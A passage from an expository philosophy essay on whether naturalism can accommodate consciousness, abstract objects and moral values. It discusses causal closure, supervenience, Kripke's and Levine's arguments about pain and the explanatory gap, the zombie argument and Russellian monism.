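# Whether Naturalism Can Explain Consciousness, Intentionality, Abstract Objects and Moral Values

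## Naturalism and what it would have to explain

Naturalism is the philosophical view that reality is the world the sciences study and contains nothing supernatural, such as gods, ghosts or immaterial souls. The word took on its present use in American debates of the first half of the twentieth century, when John Dewey, Ernest Nagel and others wanted to bring philosophy closer to science. Most philosophers now like to call themselves naturalists, and the term has broadened as a result. The British philosopher David Papineau observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) that those with weaker naturalist commitments define the term loosely enough to qualify.

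Four things have seemed hard to fit into the world as naturalism describes it. Conscious experience has a phenomenal character, what it is like to taste coffee or stub a toe, which a description of neurons seems to leave out. Thoughts have intentionality, meaning that they can be about something, even something that does not exist, such as Atlantis. Abstract objects, if there are any, are neither physical nor mental, have no place or time, and cause nothing. The usual examples are numbers and propositions, which are what people believe or assert, as distinct from the sentences they use. Moral values seem objective, in that cruelty seems wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. The Australian philosopher Huw Price calls such difficulties placement problems. His own list, in *Naturalism and the Fate of the M-Worlds* (Price 1997), is the "four Ms": morality, modality (what is possible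 or necessary), meaning and the mental.

### Strict and liberal naturalism

Naturalism can be a claim about what exists or a claim about method, that philosophy should work as science does and test its claims against observation. Many people hold both, but it is possible to hold one without the other. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in numbers because our best-supported scientific theories commit us to them. His argument uses a naturalist's method but concludes that there are objects outside space and time. The placement problems arise for naturalism about what exists.

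Naturalism has a strict and a liberal form. Strict naturalism is the view that everything is physical or wholly made up of the physical. Applied to the mind, it becomes physicalism, the view that the physical facts determine all the mental facts. Liberal naturalism rules out only God and other supernatural minds, and allows that experience, abstract objects or values may be basic features of reality. Papineau's *Notes to Naturalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names David Chalmers, who argues that consciousness is not physical, among the philosophers who use "naturalism" in a broad sense.

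An argument that pain is not a brain process would, if sound, refute strict naturalism but not the liberal form. An argument for theism, the view that a perfectly good, personal God exists and that everything else depends on God, would also have to show that theism can explain pain better than liberal naturalism can. The liberal naturalist may reply that experience is a brute fact, one with no further explanation. A successful case for physicalism would not settle whether God exists either, since a theist can agree that human minds are entirely physical.

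Carl Hempel pointed out a dilemma in defining "physical". If the word means whatever present-day physics recognises, strict naturalism is probably false, because physics will change. If it means whatever a finished physics will recognise, nobody yet knows what strict naturalism claims. Papineau avoids the dilemma by defining the physical as what is not fundamentally mental or vital (special to living things). This definition has to be limited to things in space and time, because otherwise numbers would count as physical.

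### The causal argument for physicalism

Why accept the strict view at all? Tyler Burge complained that attempts to fit the mind into a naturalistic picture resemble "political or religious ideology" more than sober philosophy. Papineau's answer is an argument with a scientific premise at its centre. With small changes of wording, it runs:

1. Mental events have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, or physical causes fix its chance. (This is causal closure.)
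3. The physical effects of mental events do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes.
4. So mental events are physical, or wholly made up of the physical.

When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, the thirst causes the arm to move, by the first premise. By the second, the movement already has a sufficient physical cause, which runs back through nerves to the motor cortex. If the thirst were separate from that physical activity, the movement would have two sufficient causes, and so would every other deliberate movement. The third premise rules this out, so the thirst cannot be separate. The clause about chance deals with quantum mechanics, on which some events have no determining cause. A non-physical will could influence such events only by changing their chances, but by closure physical causes have already fixed those chances.

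Double causation does happen. In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (2005), Papineau imagines a man who is struck by a bullet and a bolt of lightning at the same moment, by coincidence, each enough to kill him. But if mind and brain were distinct causes of everything people do, something would have to ensure that the two always occurred together, and Papineau finds no plausible mechanism. A theist could propose that God ensures it. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that God had arranged the mental and physical worlds to run in step, in a "preestablished harmony". In his version, however, the mind has no effect on the body, so he rejects the first premise rather than the third.

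Closure is the premise that needs evidence, and that evidence accumulated unevenly. René Descartes thought that nature conserves mass times speed, regardless of direction, so a mind could change the direction of particles in the brain without breaking any law. Leibniz replaced this with the conservation of momentum, which depends on direction, and of kinetic energy. In his physics, earlier physical states determine all later ones. Isaac Newton's physics again left room for mental causes, because it allowed forces as well as impacts and didn't limit the kinds of force. His followers added vital and mental forces to gravity and magnetism.

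By the middle of the nineteenth century physicists had accepted that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. Hermann von Helmholtz, whose 1847 pamphlet did much to persuade them, thought this ruled out a life force. Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* explains his reasoning. If a life force could briefly suspend a body's gravity, one could raise the body without doing work, let gravity return, and obtain work from its fall, repeating the process endlessly. Papineau concludes only that any mental force would have to obey strict laws. It could still store energy and release it later, as the old phrase "nervous energy" suggests. He argues that physiology turned scientists against such forces, because decades of research on cells, especially nerve cells, found no effects that required forces beyond those at work outside living bodies. By about 1950 belief in special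 mental forces had become a minority view, and philosophers began publishing arguments for physicalism in the same decade.

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), bases the case on particle physics instead. Experiments have confirmed the current theory for energy transfers of up to 100 billion electron volts, while the chemical reactions in a living body involve less than 100 electron volts. Brains would fall outside the theory's range only if physicists were wrong about that range by a factor of more than a billion. Carroll does not extend this claim to black holes or the Big Bang, and he grants that certainty is impossible.

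None of this proves closure. Tiehen imagines a billiard table with two non-physical substances. One is about to stop a rolling ball, but the other blocks it, and the ball drops into the pocket just as physics predicts. No energy has appeared or vanished. Yet the second substance is a cause of the outcome, since without it the ball would have stopped. So even the complete physical truth does not entail closure. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Papineau's case, because his case is inductive and nobody has found evidence of such substances.

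A more awkward objection is that fundamental physics may not involve causes. Its equations relate a system's state at one time to its state at another, without identifying either as the cause. *Causal Stance* (2026) concludes that "physical causal closure" is undefined in the language of physics alone. Papineau's fallback is to drop causes from the premise and say that physical laws and earlier physical states determine all physical events, or their chances. This premise would still rule out a mind that made an independent difference to physical events. Dualists, who hold that mind and body are distinct, also object. Lowe, in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, argues that some naturalistic forms of dualism, on which minds emerge from physical systems, are consistent with any closure principle strong enough to be interesting and weak enough to be believable.

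The argument applies only to things that have physical effects. If numbers cause nothing, the first premise is false of them, and the same may be true of moral facts. It would also be true of experience if, as Chalmers has argued, brain processes produce conscious states that have no effects of their own, a view called epiphenomenalism. Closure permits this because, as Montero explains in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, it restricts what can act on the physical world, not what the physical world can act on. But conscious states would then be effects that are never causes, and there are no other examples of this in nature. Closure does raise the question of how anyone could find out about numbers or values if they never affect a brain.

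### Supervenience and the example of water

The conclusion of the causal argument does not require each type of thought to be one type of brain state. Human beings, and perhaps creatures built quite differently, can think about the square root of two without sharing any particular brain state. Many physicalists therefore claim only that mental facts supervene on physical facts. A-facts supervene on B-facts if nothing could differ in its A-facts without differing in its B-facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces physicalism with David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. Two such pictures could not differ in how symmetrical or cluttered they are without differing somewhere in their dots. Physicalists think mental facts are related to physical facts as the picture's patterns are related to its dots.

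Not every property of a painting supervenes on its intrinsic physical properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy has exactly the same colours and shapes, but it is not a painting by El Greco, because who painted a canvas depends on its history.

Jaegwon Kim objected that even if thirst supervenes on a brain state, the arm's movement still has two causes unless the thirst and the brain state are strictly identical. The usual reply is that the two causes are not independent. Given the brain state, nothing more has to exist for there to be thirst, so it is no coincidence that both cause the movement.

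Supervenience, though, is only a pattern in how facts vary. It may be a sign that one thing depends on another, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* notes, but it is not the dependence itself. Many philosophers accept that moral facts supervene on natural facts, including some who think moral facts are not natural. Anything that could not have been otherwise also supervenes trivially on the physical. The truths of arithmetic, for example, never vary, so they never vary without a physical difference. A God who existed necessarily would supervene in the same way, which is reason enough not to define strict naturalism by supervenience alone.

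A strict naturalist would like something closer to the case of water. People long knew water as the clear liquid that fills rivers, freezes in winter and boils over a fire. Chemists discovered that it is H2O, and the behaviour of those molecules explains the freezing and the boiling. This identity holds necessarily, but it is a posteriori, meaning that people can learn it only through observation and not by reflecting on the word "water". Nobody who knows the chemistry still wonders why H2O should be accompanied by water. Pain may be different, since many philosophers see an explanatory gap there, meaning that physical facts do not seem to explain why an experience has its phenomenal character. In ethics, some naturalists use the water case to answer G. E. Moore, who argued that whether a thing is good stays an open question however fully one describes its natural properties.

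### What a naturalist can reply, and what a theist can offer

A naturalist can identify the puzzling thing with something natural, as chemists did with water. A second option is to deny that the thing exists and explain why it seems to. J. L. Mackie held that moral judgements are false, and Hartry Field treats mathematics as a useful fiction that science could in principle do without. A third is to reinterpret the talk, so that "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude or a prescription rather than reporting a moral fact. The remaining option is to accept the thing as basic, which means giving up strict naturalism for the liberal kind.

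These replies work better in some cases than in others. It is hard to see what natural thing the number seven could be. Denying that pain exists looks implausible, because someone who seems to themselves to be in pain is already hurting.

Price favours reinterpretation in every case. He thinks placement problems arise because philosophers assume that words like "wrong", "seven" and "believes" each stand for something, and then search the physical world for it. He would have naturalists start instead with the speakers, who are certainly part of nature, and ask what they do with such words and why creatures like them came to use them. If the answer doesn't involve a relation between the word and some object, there is no object left to place. He adds that the search fails for words such as "refers", because the searcher has to rely on reference to look for it. Price (2014) defends this point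 in *Representationalism Revisited* against Diego Lawler and Eleonora Orlando. The proposal is appealing for morals and mathematics but helps much less with experience, because explaining why people say "that hurts" does not yet explain the pain. And if no words work by standing for things, it is unclear why physics should be the standard for what exists.

A theistic explanation appeals to God's nature, thoughts, purposes or commands. Propositions might be God's thoughts, moral duties might be God's commands, and there might be conscious creatures because God had a reason to want them. These explanations cite a personal agent rather than a law of nature, much as we might explain a letter by what its writer meant to say. But theists conceive of God as already having a mind with thoughts about things, so they explain human minds by another mind that has no explanation of the same kind. A liberal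 naturalist who treats experience as basic will ask why it is better to stop at God's mind than at experience itself.

### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran what it lists as its most recent survey of the profession in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23 percent) completed the survey. The percentages below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, include everyone who accepted a view or leaned toward it, and exclude those who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. The remaining respondents gave another answer.

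| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism about the mind | 51.9% | 32.1% |
| Platonism (abstract objects exist) | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 26.1% |
| Theism | 18.9% | 66.9% |

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. A philosopher can accept it and still be a strict naturalist. Of the roughly one thousand respondents to a more detailed question, 31.6 percent chose a naturalist form of realism and 26.6 percent a non-naturalist one. Specialists in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge were more likely than others to respond, but correcting for speciality and gender changed few results by more than three percentage points.

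The sample included 335 theists, 556 respondents who rejected physicalism and 629 platonists. Even if every theist belonged to both of the larger groups, 221 respondents would have rejected physicalism without endorsing theism, and 294 would have accepted abstract objects without endorsing it.

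## Pain and nerve fibres: what an identity leaves unexplained

Physicalists who take water as their model expect pain to turn out to be some physical process. Philosophers usually use "pain is the firing of C-fibres" as a stand-in for that discovery. Nobody now takes the sentence literally, because C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry signals from damaged tissue to the spinal cord. The arguments about it also apply to any other physical process. The American philosopher Saul Kripke, who admitted that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres, raised the best-known objection to such identities in *Naming and Necessity* (1980).

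### Kripke's argument

A rigid designator is a term, such as "Benjamin Franklin", that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "The inventor of bifocals" is not rigid, because if somebody else had invented them, the phrase would have picked out that person. So it is only contingently true that Franklin was the inventor of bifocals, meaning that it could have been false. But a true identity statement between two rigid designators could not have been false. For example, "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" name the same man, so Twain could not have existed without being Clemens.

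Many physicalists had thought of pain on the model of Franklin. A brain state counts as pain, they said, because of its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it goes on to cause, and the same state might have had some other role. Kripke replied that on this view the very pain you now feel could have existed without being a pain, or even a mental state. He found that absurd, and concluded that "pain" is rigid. With small changes of wording, his argument runs:

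1. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, it is so necessarily, and neither could occur without the other.
2. It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without pain, and for pain to occur without C-fibres.
3. Physicalists cannot explain this appearance away as they can for heat.
4. So pain is probably not the firing of C-fibres.

Heat without moving molecules also seems possible, although heat is the motion of molecules. Kripke's explanation is that people who think they are imagining this are really imagining something else that produces the same sensation. Such a thing is possible, but it would not be heat. This explanation works because heat is distinct from the sensation of heat. It doesn't work for pain, because anyone who feels exactly as if they were in pain is in pain, so nothing else can feel like pain. And to imagine C-fibres firing without being felt as pain is to imagine them firing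 without pain.

Kripke also puts the point as a story about creation. To make heat, God only had to set molecules moving, and making creatures who would feel it was a further task. To make C-fibres fire, God only had to create bodies with the right nerves. But it seems that God had to do more to create pain, since the creatures might have felt the firing as a tickle, as warmth or not at all. If God had that choice, the firing and the pain are two different things. The argument doesn't depend on God existing, since the story is only a way of asking whether pain must follow from the firing of C-fibres.

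According to Farkas's *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, the Australian physicalist David Armstrong answered that he had never meant his descriptions of brain states to be rigid. This doesn't help much, since anyone can give the state a rigid name and run the argument again, as Kripke suggested. The third premise is easier to resist, because Kripke shows only that one way of explaining the appearance fails, and he grants that there may be others.

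### Levine's explanatory gap

In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), the American philosopher Joseph Levine thought that a physicalist could still identify pain with the firing of nerve fibres, even though people can conceive of one without the other. What people can conceive shows something about their knowledge, and Kripke himself had taught philosophers to separate that from what is possible. Levine still wanted to know why heat's identity with molecular motion stops seeming contingent, while pain's identity with nerve-fibre firing does not.

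His answer is that "heat is the motion of molecules" leaves nothing about heat unexplained. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever makes the mercury in thermometers expand, makes some gases rise and gives us sensations of warmth. This causal role exhausted their notion of heat, and physics shows how moving molecules could fill it. (Why warmth feels as it does remains unexplained, but Levine counts that as part of the problem about experience.)

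Pain has a causal role too. Injury causes it, and people in pain try to make it stop. If a pin excites nerve endings that excite C-fibres, and these make the hand withdraw, then the C-fibres explain how pain plays this role. But people also know pain by how it feels, and nothing about C-fibres seems to fit that feeling better than another. Levine makes the same point about colour. A full account of the eye and brain would describe one process for seeing a ripe apple and another for seeing a cucumber, but we can just as easily imagine the two experiences swapped.

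Functionalists identify pain with something more abstract, a state defined by its causal role. Many kinds of body could have this state, much as many kinds of computer can run the same program, which would explain why there could be pain without C-fibres. Ned Block objected that the population of China could in principle be organised so that the nation as a whole had this state, and it is doubtful that the nation would be in pain. Levine adds that one can still ask why a state with that role should feel like anything in particular.

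Explanations have to stop somewhere. Levine's example is the gravitational constant, which appears in the laws that explain why bodies fall but which, he had been told, follows from no deeper law. This brute fact doesn't trouble him. He thinks a brute link between C-fibres and pain would be worse, because consciousness appears only in highly organised physical systems. Physicalism, as he understands it, allows brute facts about the fundamental quantities of physics. It implies that everything else occurs through some mechanism that physics can describe and that lets us understand why it occurs, so it leaves no room for brute facts about organisms.

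This is an objection to physicalists on their own terms. Liberal naturalists have made no such promise, and they can treat the link between brains and experience as a basic law of nature. It would still be an odd law, because it would apply to nervous systems, while the other basic laws we know of apply to particles and fields.

Levine's second argument uses David Lewis's example of an alien with a hydraulic nervous system. When the alien is injured, its "D-valves" open and it behaves exactly as a person in pain does. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the alien doesn't have our pain, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves, in which case the alien does. All the evidence from human beings and from the alien's behaviour fits both hypotheses. If C-fibres explained how pain feels, scientists could look for the property responsible and check whether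 D-valves had it too. Without an explanation, nobody can tell how similar to us a creature must be to feel what we feel. So an identity of this kind might be true even though nobody could ever find out which one it was.

Sydney Shoemaker had proposed a rule that would exclude the second hypothesis. Since C-fibres alone explain what pain does in human beings, the rule would keep D-valves out of an account of what pain is. Levine answers that the rule assumes the disputed claim that the feel of pain goes with its causal role. His argument is good, but it does not favour dualism, because a dualist who believes in laws connecting brains with experience has no better way to find out whether those laws cover D-valves.

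Levine's 1983 claim was about what physicalists can explain and know, and he did not conclude from it that physicalism is false. He kept to this position in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, where he accepted that physicalism leaves experience unexplained but not that it leaves experience out of the world. He later came to see the gap as a positive argument against physicalism, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing his 2018 collection of essays, quotes his remark that he had "of late come closer to Chalmers". Chalmers regards the argument as a demonstration, while Levine regards it as an inference to the best explanation. He argues that every attempt to close the gap has failed, as one would expect if experience were something beyond the physical. In 2019, according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he said that he was strongly inclined to the view that conscious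 states arise from physical ones through basic laws of their own.

Levine's later chapter, in *Cognitive Phenomenology*, proposes an alternative to physicalism. He drops the requirement that everything mental must consist of something non-mental, and posits a basic relation of "Acquaintance" between a subject and whatever appears to it. He thinks that brain processes probably cause this relation, but that it does not consist of them. This is liberal naturalism, because it posits nothing supernatural. But it faces a problem that his earlier view did not. If experience is something over and above the brain, the causal argument for physicalism applies to it, and Levine has to explain how an experience could make a hand move.

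### Do identities need explaining?

Papineau (2010) argues in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* that there was never an explanatory gap to close. He points out that nobody can sensibly ask why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. One can ask why he used two names, or how people found out that he did, but not why he was himself. Likewise, if pain is the firing of C-fibres, it makes no sense to ask why the two occur together.

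The obvious reply is that the identity of pain with C-fibre firing is puzzling, while the identity of water with H2O is not. A common explanation is that someone who knew all the physical facts could work out the facts about water a priori, that is, by reflection and without further observation. They would look for whatever fits the everyday notion of water. But they could not work out a priori that anything hurts. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker disputed the claim about water in 1999. They argued that the truths about water do not follow a priori from physics either, yet science explains water perfectly well. If they are right, the fact that nobody can derive the feel of pain from physics should not count against a physical explanation of pain.

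David Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defend the contrast. They imagine someone who has suspended all other beliefs about the world and receives four bodies of information:

- all the truths of microphysics, including the laws;
- all the truths about what every experience is like;
- a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what these truths imply;
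- a "you are here" marker, which tells the reasoner who they are and what time it is.

The positions, masses and motions of the particles determine the shape, composition and behaviour of larger bodies, since the two levels differ only in scale. The truths about experience include how those bodies look and taste. The reasoner now knows that the clear, drinkable liquid in the surrounding rivers and lakes is H2O. Anyone who has the concept of water can conclude that this liquid is water. If the information had described the liquid as XYZ instead of H2O, they would have concluded that water is XYZ.

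This does not require a definition of water. Chalmers and Jackson compare the case to a famous example about knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can tell without making any enquiries that Smith's belief is true but isn't knowledge, even though philosophers had tried and failed for four decades to define "knowledge".

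Papineau offers other identities that do not follow from physics but puzzle nobody, such as "today is Tuesday". Chalmers and Jackson can reply that this one follows once the reasoner knows what time it is, which is why they include the marker. Names are harder, because different speakers attach a name to its bearer in different ways. In Chalmers and Jackson's example, Urbain Le Verrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet is disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while his wife uses it for whatever he is looking for. They answer that both could identify the planet given enough information, though she would need to know about his intentions. Thomas Polger is not persuaded. He sides with Block and Stalnaker and holds that water remains a counterexample to the demand for a priori explanation.

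The case for water seems to me the stronger part of Chalmers and Jackson's position, because it is hard to say what further observation the reasoner would need.

But their premises include the truths about experience. If their argument works, facts about water follow from physics and experience together. They leave open whether facts about experience follow from physics alone. If those facts do not, experience is an exception among the things science explains, as Levine thought. Whether that would make physicalism false is a separate question, and the zombie argument depends on the answer.

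Papineau doubts that a derivation would explain anything. It could not explain why the identity holds, since identities have no explanation. People can have good reason to believe an identity without deriving it, for example because the two things always occur together. Once they accept that pain is C-fibre firing, however they came to accept it, they can explain why injury causes pain and why pain makes people withdraw.

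Papineau traces the sense of a gap to a dualism that even physicalists retain when they say that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it. Such phrases imply two distinct things, as when fire gives rise to smoke, whereas H2O does not give rise to water because it is water. Papineau considers several explanations for this dualism. The psychologist Paul Bloom suggests that infants develop one mental system for thinking about minds and another for thinking about bodies, and that nothing engages both. Papineau objects that this would make all mental states seem non-physical, yet nobody feels that your unspoken belief that Jack stole the tarts must be something beyond your brain. He prefers an explanation based on phenomenal concepts, which people use to think about their own experiences.

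Papineau denies that the intuition is any evidence for dualism. If physical causes are sufficient for everything people say and do, non-physical pains could not be what makes people believe in them. People would believe in them just as firmly if there were none. This argument is effective only against dualists who accept causal closure.

Papineau is right that nobody has to explain why a thing is itself. His reply is weaker against the hydraulic alien, because we have to know which identity is true before we can accept it without further explanation. The constant correlation between pain and C-fibres in human beings supports identifying pain with "C-fibres" and with "C-fibres or D-valves" equally well.

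### Why pain feels bad

Farkas tries to narrow the gap by dividing Levine's question into two. The first is why the firing of C-fibres feels like pain rather than like pleasure or the smell of gasoline. The second is why it feels like anything. She thinks the first has an answer. C-fibres have the causal role of pain, and the feel of pain suits that role. Pain is unpleasant, so people try to stop it. It seems to be in a particular part of the body, so they know where to look for the injury, and worse injuries usually hurt more.

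A smell could not take the place of pain. If damage to your knee made you smell onions and damage to your hand made you smell burnt toast, then after a fall you would have to tell the two smells apart and remember what each one meant. You would also need a different smell for every other part of the body. Swapping red and green is easier to imagine, but Farkas regards that pair as unusual and notes that some philosophers doubt that even those two colours could be swapped without affecting behaviour.

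John Locke held that God simply chose which sensation to attach to which motion of particles. Farkas observes that this amounts to saying we can find no intelligible reason for the connection. On her account, pain was a wise choice for injuries. A theist may treat this fit between pain and injury as evidence of design. A naturalist can reply that pain makes people withdraw because it is unpleasant, so the fit needs no designer. This reply works only if the feel of pain has effects. Epiphenomenalists deny that it does, so they face the puzzle of why injuries hurt instead of feeling pleasant.

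Farkas does not claim to explain why there are any feelings at all. The brain processes some visual information unconsciously, including much of what guides the hand towards an object, while other visual processing produces experiences. The fit between how an experience feels and the role it plays cannot explain why only some of this processing is conscious.

### What experiments on the brain can settle

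Neuroscientists can investigate which brain processes go with experience, and they have proposed rival theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of integrated causal structure, which its supporters locate mainly towards the back of the cortex.

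In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, published a test of both theories in *Nature*. Supporters of each theory had helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on what each predicted. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

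Both theories got some things right. Activity at the back of the cortex lasted about as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory predicted, but areas there did not show the sustained synchrony that the theory also required. Frontal and visual areas did synchronise in a way that depended on what the person saw, which fits workspace theory. Workspace theory also predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the picture vanished, which the researchers mostly failed to find. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some details of what people saw, such as which way a face was turned.

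Results like these help physicalists decide which physical process to identify with seeing a face. But a dualist who believes in laws linking brains with experience would expect the same recordings, so they do not show that the experience is that process. A clear victory for either theory would not have answered Levine either. Even if integrated information theory had passed every test, one could still ask why the causal structure it describes feels like anything. The alien would also remain a problem, because recordings from human brains cannot show whether pain requires neurons or only something organised in the same way.

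## Zombies: whether a physical duplicate could lack experience

Levine first thought that physicalism might be true even though it leaves experience unexplained. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, uses the idea of zombies to argue that ordinary forms of physicalism are false. In philosophy, a zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person, but it has no experiences, so there is nothing it is like to be one. It still behaves exactly as the person does. For example, it pulls its hand away from a flame, praises the smell of coffee and might write a book about consciousness.

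In 1931, G. F. Stout described a world in which human bodies built bridges, spoke in Parliament and argued about materialism without any experience (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Zombies*). He found this incredible and used it as an objection to epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no physical effects. Robert Kirk introduced zombies in 1974 as an argument against physicalism. According to Sepetyi (2021), the argument drew little attention until Chalmers revived it in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Kirk had changed his mind by then, and he now argues that zombies are impossible.

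Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist. Dualists can agree with physicalists that the laws of nature rule them out, so any working brain like yours will have experiences like yours. The two sides disagree about whether zombies could have existed if the laws had been different. Physicalists must say they could not, because they hold that the physical facts alone determine all the mental facts.

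### Chalmers's argument

Let P be all the truths of microphysics and Q some truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. With small changes of wording, the argument runs:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The third premise follows from what physicalism says, with one adjustment. A physicalist can allow that some possible world contains all our physics plus a ghost, as long as our world has no ghosts. So either Q must be a truth that adding things to the world could not make false, or P must include the statement that the world contains nothing more than the physics requires.

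The zombie argument depends heavily on what "conceivable" means. Something may seem conceivable at first and still be impossible. For example, people can understand what a circle's circumference and diameter are and still suppose that their ratio is a fraction of whole numbers, which it could not be. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, requires ideal conceivability, which means that no a priori reasoning, however good, could rule the supposition out. Humans are not ideal reasoners, but he thinks we can still recognise some cases. We know, for example, that nobody could work out by reflection alone whether there is a table in this room.

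The argument would also work with a less strange creature than a zombie. It would be enough if a physical duplicate of you could briefly see a slightly different shade than you do somewhere in the background of its visual field.

### Why water is not a counterexample

Water seems to be a counterexample to the claim that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible. Reflection alone cannot rule out that water is something other than H2O, but if water is H2O, it is necessarily H2O.

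Chalmers replies that people who conceive of water without H2O are thinking of a possible world, one where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and lakes is some other compound, XYZ. Their only mistake is describing it as a world where water is not H2O.

He explains the mistake with two-dimensional semantics, which evaluates a sentence at a possible world in two ways. One way is to suppose that the world is our own. If chemists announced that our lakes had always contained XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ and that "water is H2O" is false. A sentence's primary intension is its truth value at each possible world when evaluated this way.

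The other way is to hold fixed what our lakes actually contain and ask what would have been true if things had gone differently. Since our word "water" refers to H2O, a lake of XYZ would have contained something that merely resembles water, and "Water is H2O" would still have been true. Evaluating the sentence at different worlds in this way gives its secondary intension.

| World | "Water is H2O", supposing this world is ours | "Water is H2O", supposing this world is only a way things could have gone |
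|---|---|---|
| H2O in the lakes | True | True |
| XYZ in the lakes | False | True |

Nobody can know a priori that water is H2O, because the middle column contains a "false", but the identity is still necessary because the right-hand column contains only "true". Chalmers's principle concerns the middle column. He holds that if a claim is ideally conceivable, some possible world would make it true if that world turned out to be ours. "Water is not H2O" fits this principle, because the XYZ world would make it true in this way.

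### The exact conclusion

Physicalism is a claim about how things could have gone, so it concerns secondary intensions. Chalmers therefore has to argue from the primary possibility of zombies to their secondary possibility.

XYZ can look and taste like water without being water, but, as Kripke argued, anything that feels like pain is pain. A sentence such as "someone is in pain" should therefore have the same truth value at a world whether we treat that world as actual or as counterfactual.

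The terms of physics are harder. "Mass" may pick out whatever property makes things resist acceleration and attract one another. Suppose that in some other world a different property, "schmass", does this job. If that world turned out to be ours, we should say that its particles have mass. If it is only a way things could have gone, they have schmass instead. So the zombie world that people conceive of may match ours in its whole physical structure and yet differ in the properties that underlie the structure. Perhaps that difference is the reason its inhabitants feel nothing. In that case our own experiences depend on the underlying properties, and this view is Russellian monism. The full argument allows for it:

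1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If so, some possible world would make "P and not Q" true if it turned out to be ours.
3. If there is such a world, then either P could have been true without Q, or Russellian monism is true.
4. If P could have been true without Q, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

### Russellian monism

Bertrand Russell observed in the 1920s that physics describes things only by how they relate to each other and to us. A particle's mass is a tendency to resist acceleration, and its charge is a tendency to attract and repel. Physics leaves open what the particle is like in itself. Russellian monists suggest that the properties physics leaves out are the basis of experience. On one version, these properties are themselves experiences, so there is something it is like to be an electron. On the other, they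 are "protophenomenal", meaning they are not experiences but together make up experiences when matter forms something like a brain.

If this is right, experience can have effects without violating causal closure, because it underlies the physical causes themselves. The main difficulty is the combination problem, which goes back to William James. A person's experience is unified and belongs to one subject, and nobody knows how the separate natures of billions of particles could combine to produce that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the view leaves a brute fact, because another property could have played the role of mass without yielding any experience, and there seems to be no explanation of why the one in our world does yield it.

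A liberal naturalist can accept either version, since neither involves a supernatural mind. Whether a strict naturalist can depends on what "physical" means. Chalmers suggests that the view may fit the letter of materialism while sharing the spirit of its opponents. If the physical is whatever is not fundamentally mental, as Papineau proposes, then the version in which electrons have experiences is excluded, but the version with protophenomenal properties seems to qualify. A strict naturalist who accepted the second version would be relying on properties that no physical theory describes, and would seem to give up most of the original motive for strict naturalism.

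### Whether zombies survive reflection

Daniel Dennett denies that anyone has properly conceived of a zombie. He holds that consciousness is a large collection of capacities for handling information, and that a zombie would have all of them. He compares believers in zombies to vitalists who insist that life poses a further "hard problem" after biologists have explained growth, metabolism and reproduction.

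Chalmers answers that vitalists mostly doubted whether a mechanism could do these things. Once biologists showed that it could, nothing was left to explain. With consciousness, the experience still seems to need explaining. He also offers a general argument that better reasoning will not help. Physics describes the structure of things and how it changes over time. From this one can derive only further facts about structure and change, such as those of chemistry or behaviour. How coffee tastes is not a fact of that kind. New physical theories will also describe structure and change, so they will not help either, unless they describe the intrinsic properties that Russellian monists believe in.

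Dennett would reject the claim about coffee, because he thinks a full account of what the brain does with the taste would leave nothing out. Chalmers accepts that the dispute usually ends here, in a clash of intuitions. Chalmers has the more common intuition, and he is right that Dennett needs a strong argument to overturn it. But Dennett's position is coherent, and what seems obvious about experience could be wrong.

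### Necessity without a priori knowledge

Other physicalists, including Papineau, grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They say the link between brain and experience is necessary, even though reflection alone could not reveal it. Like Levine in 1983, they distinguish what is conceivable from what is possible.

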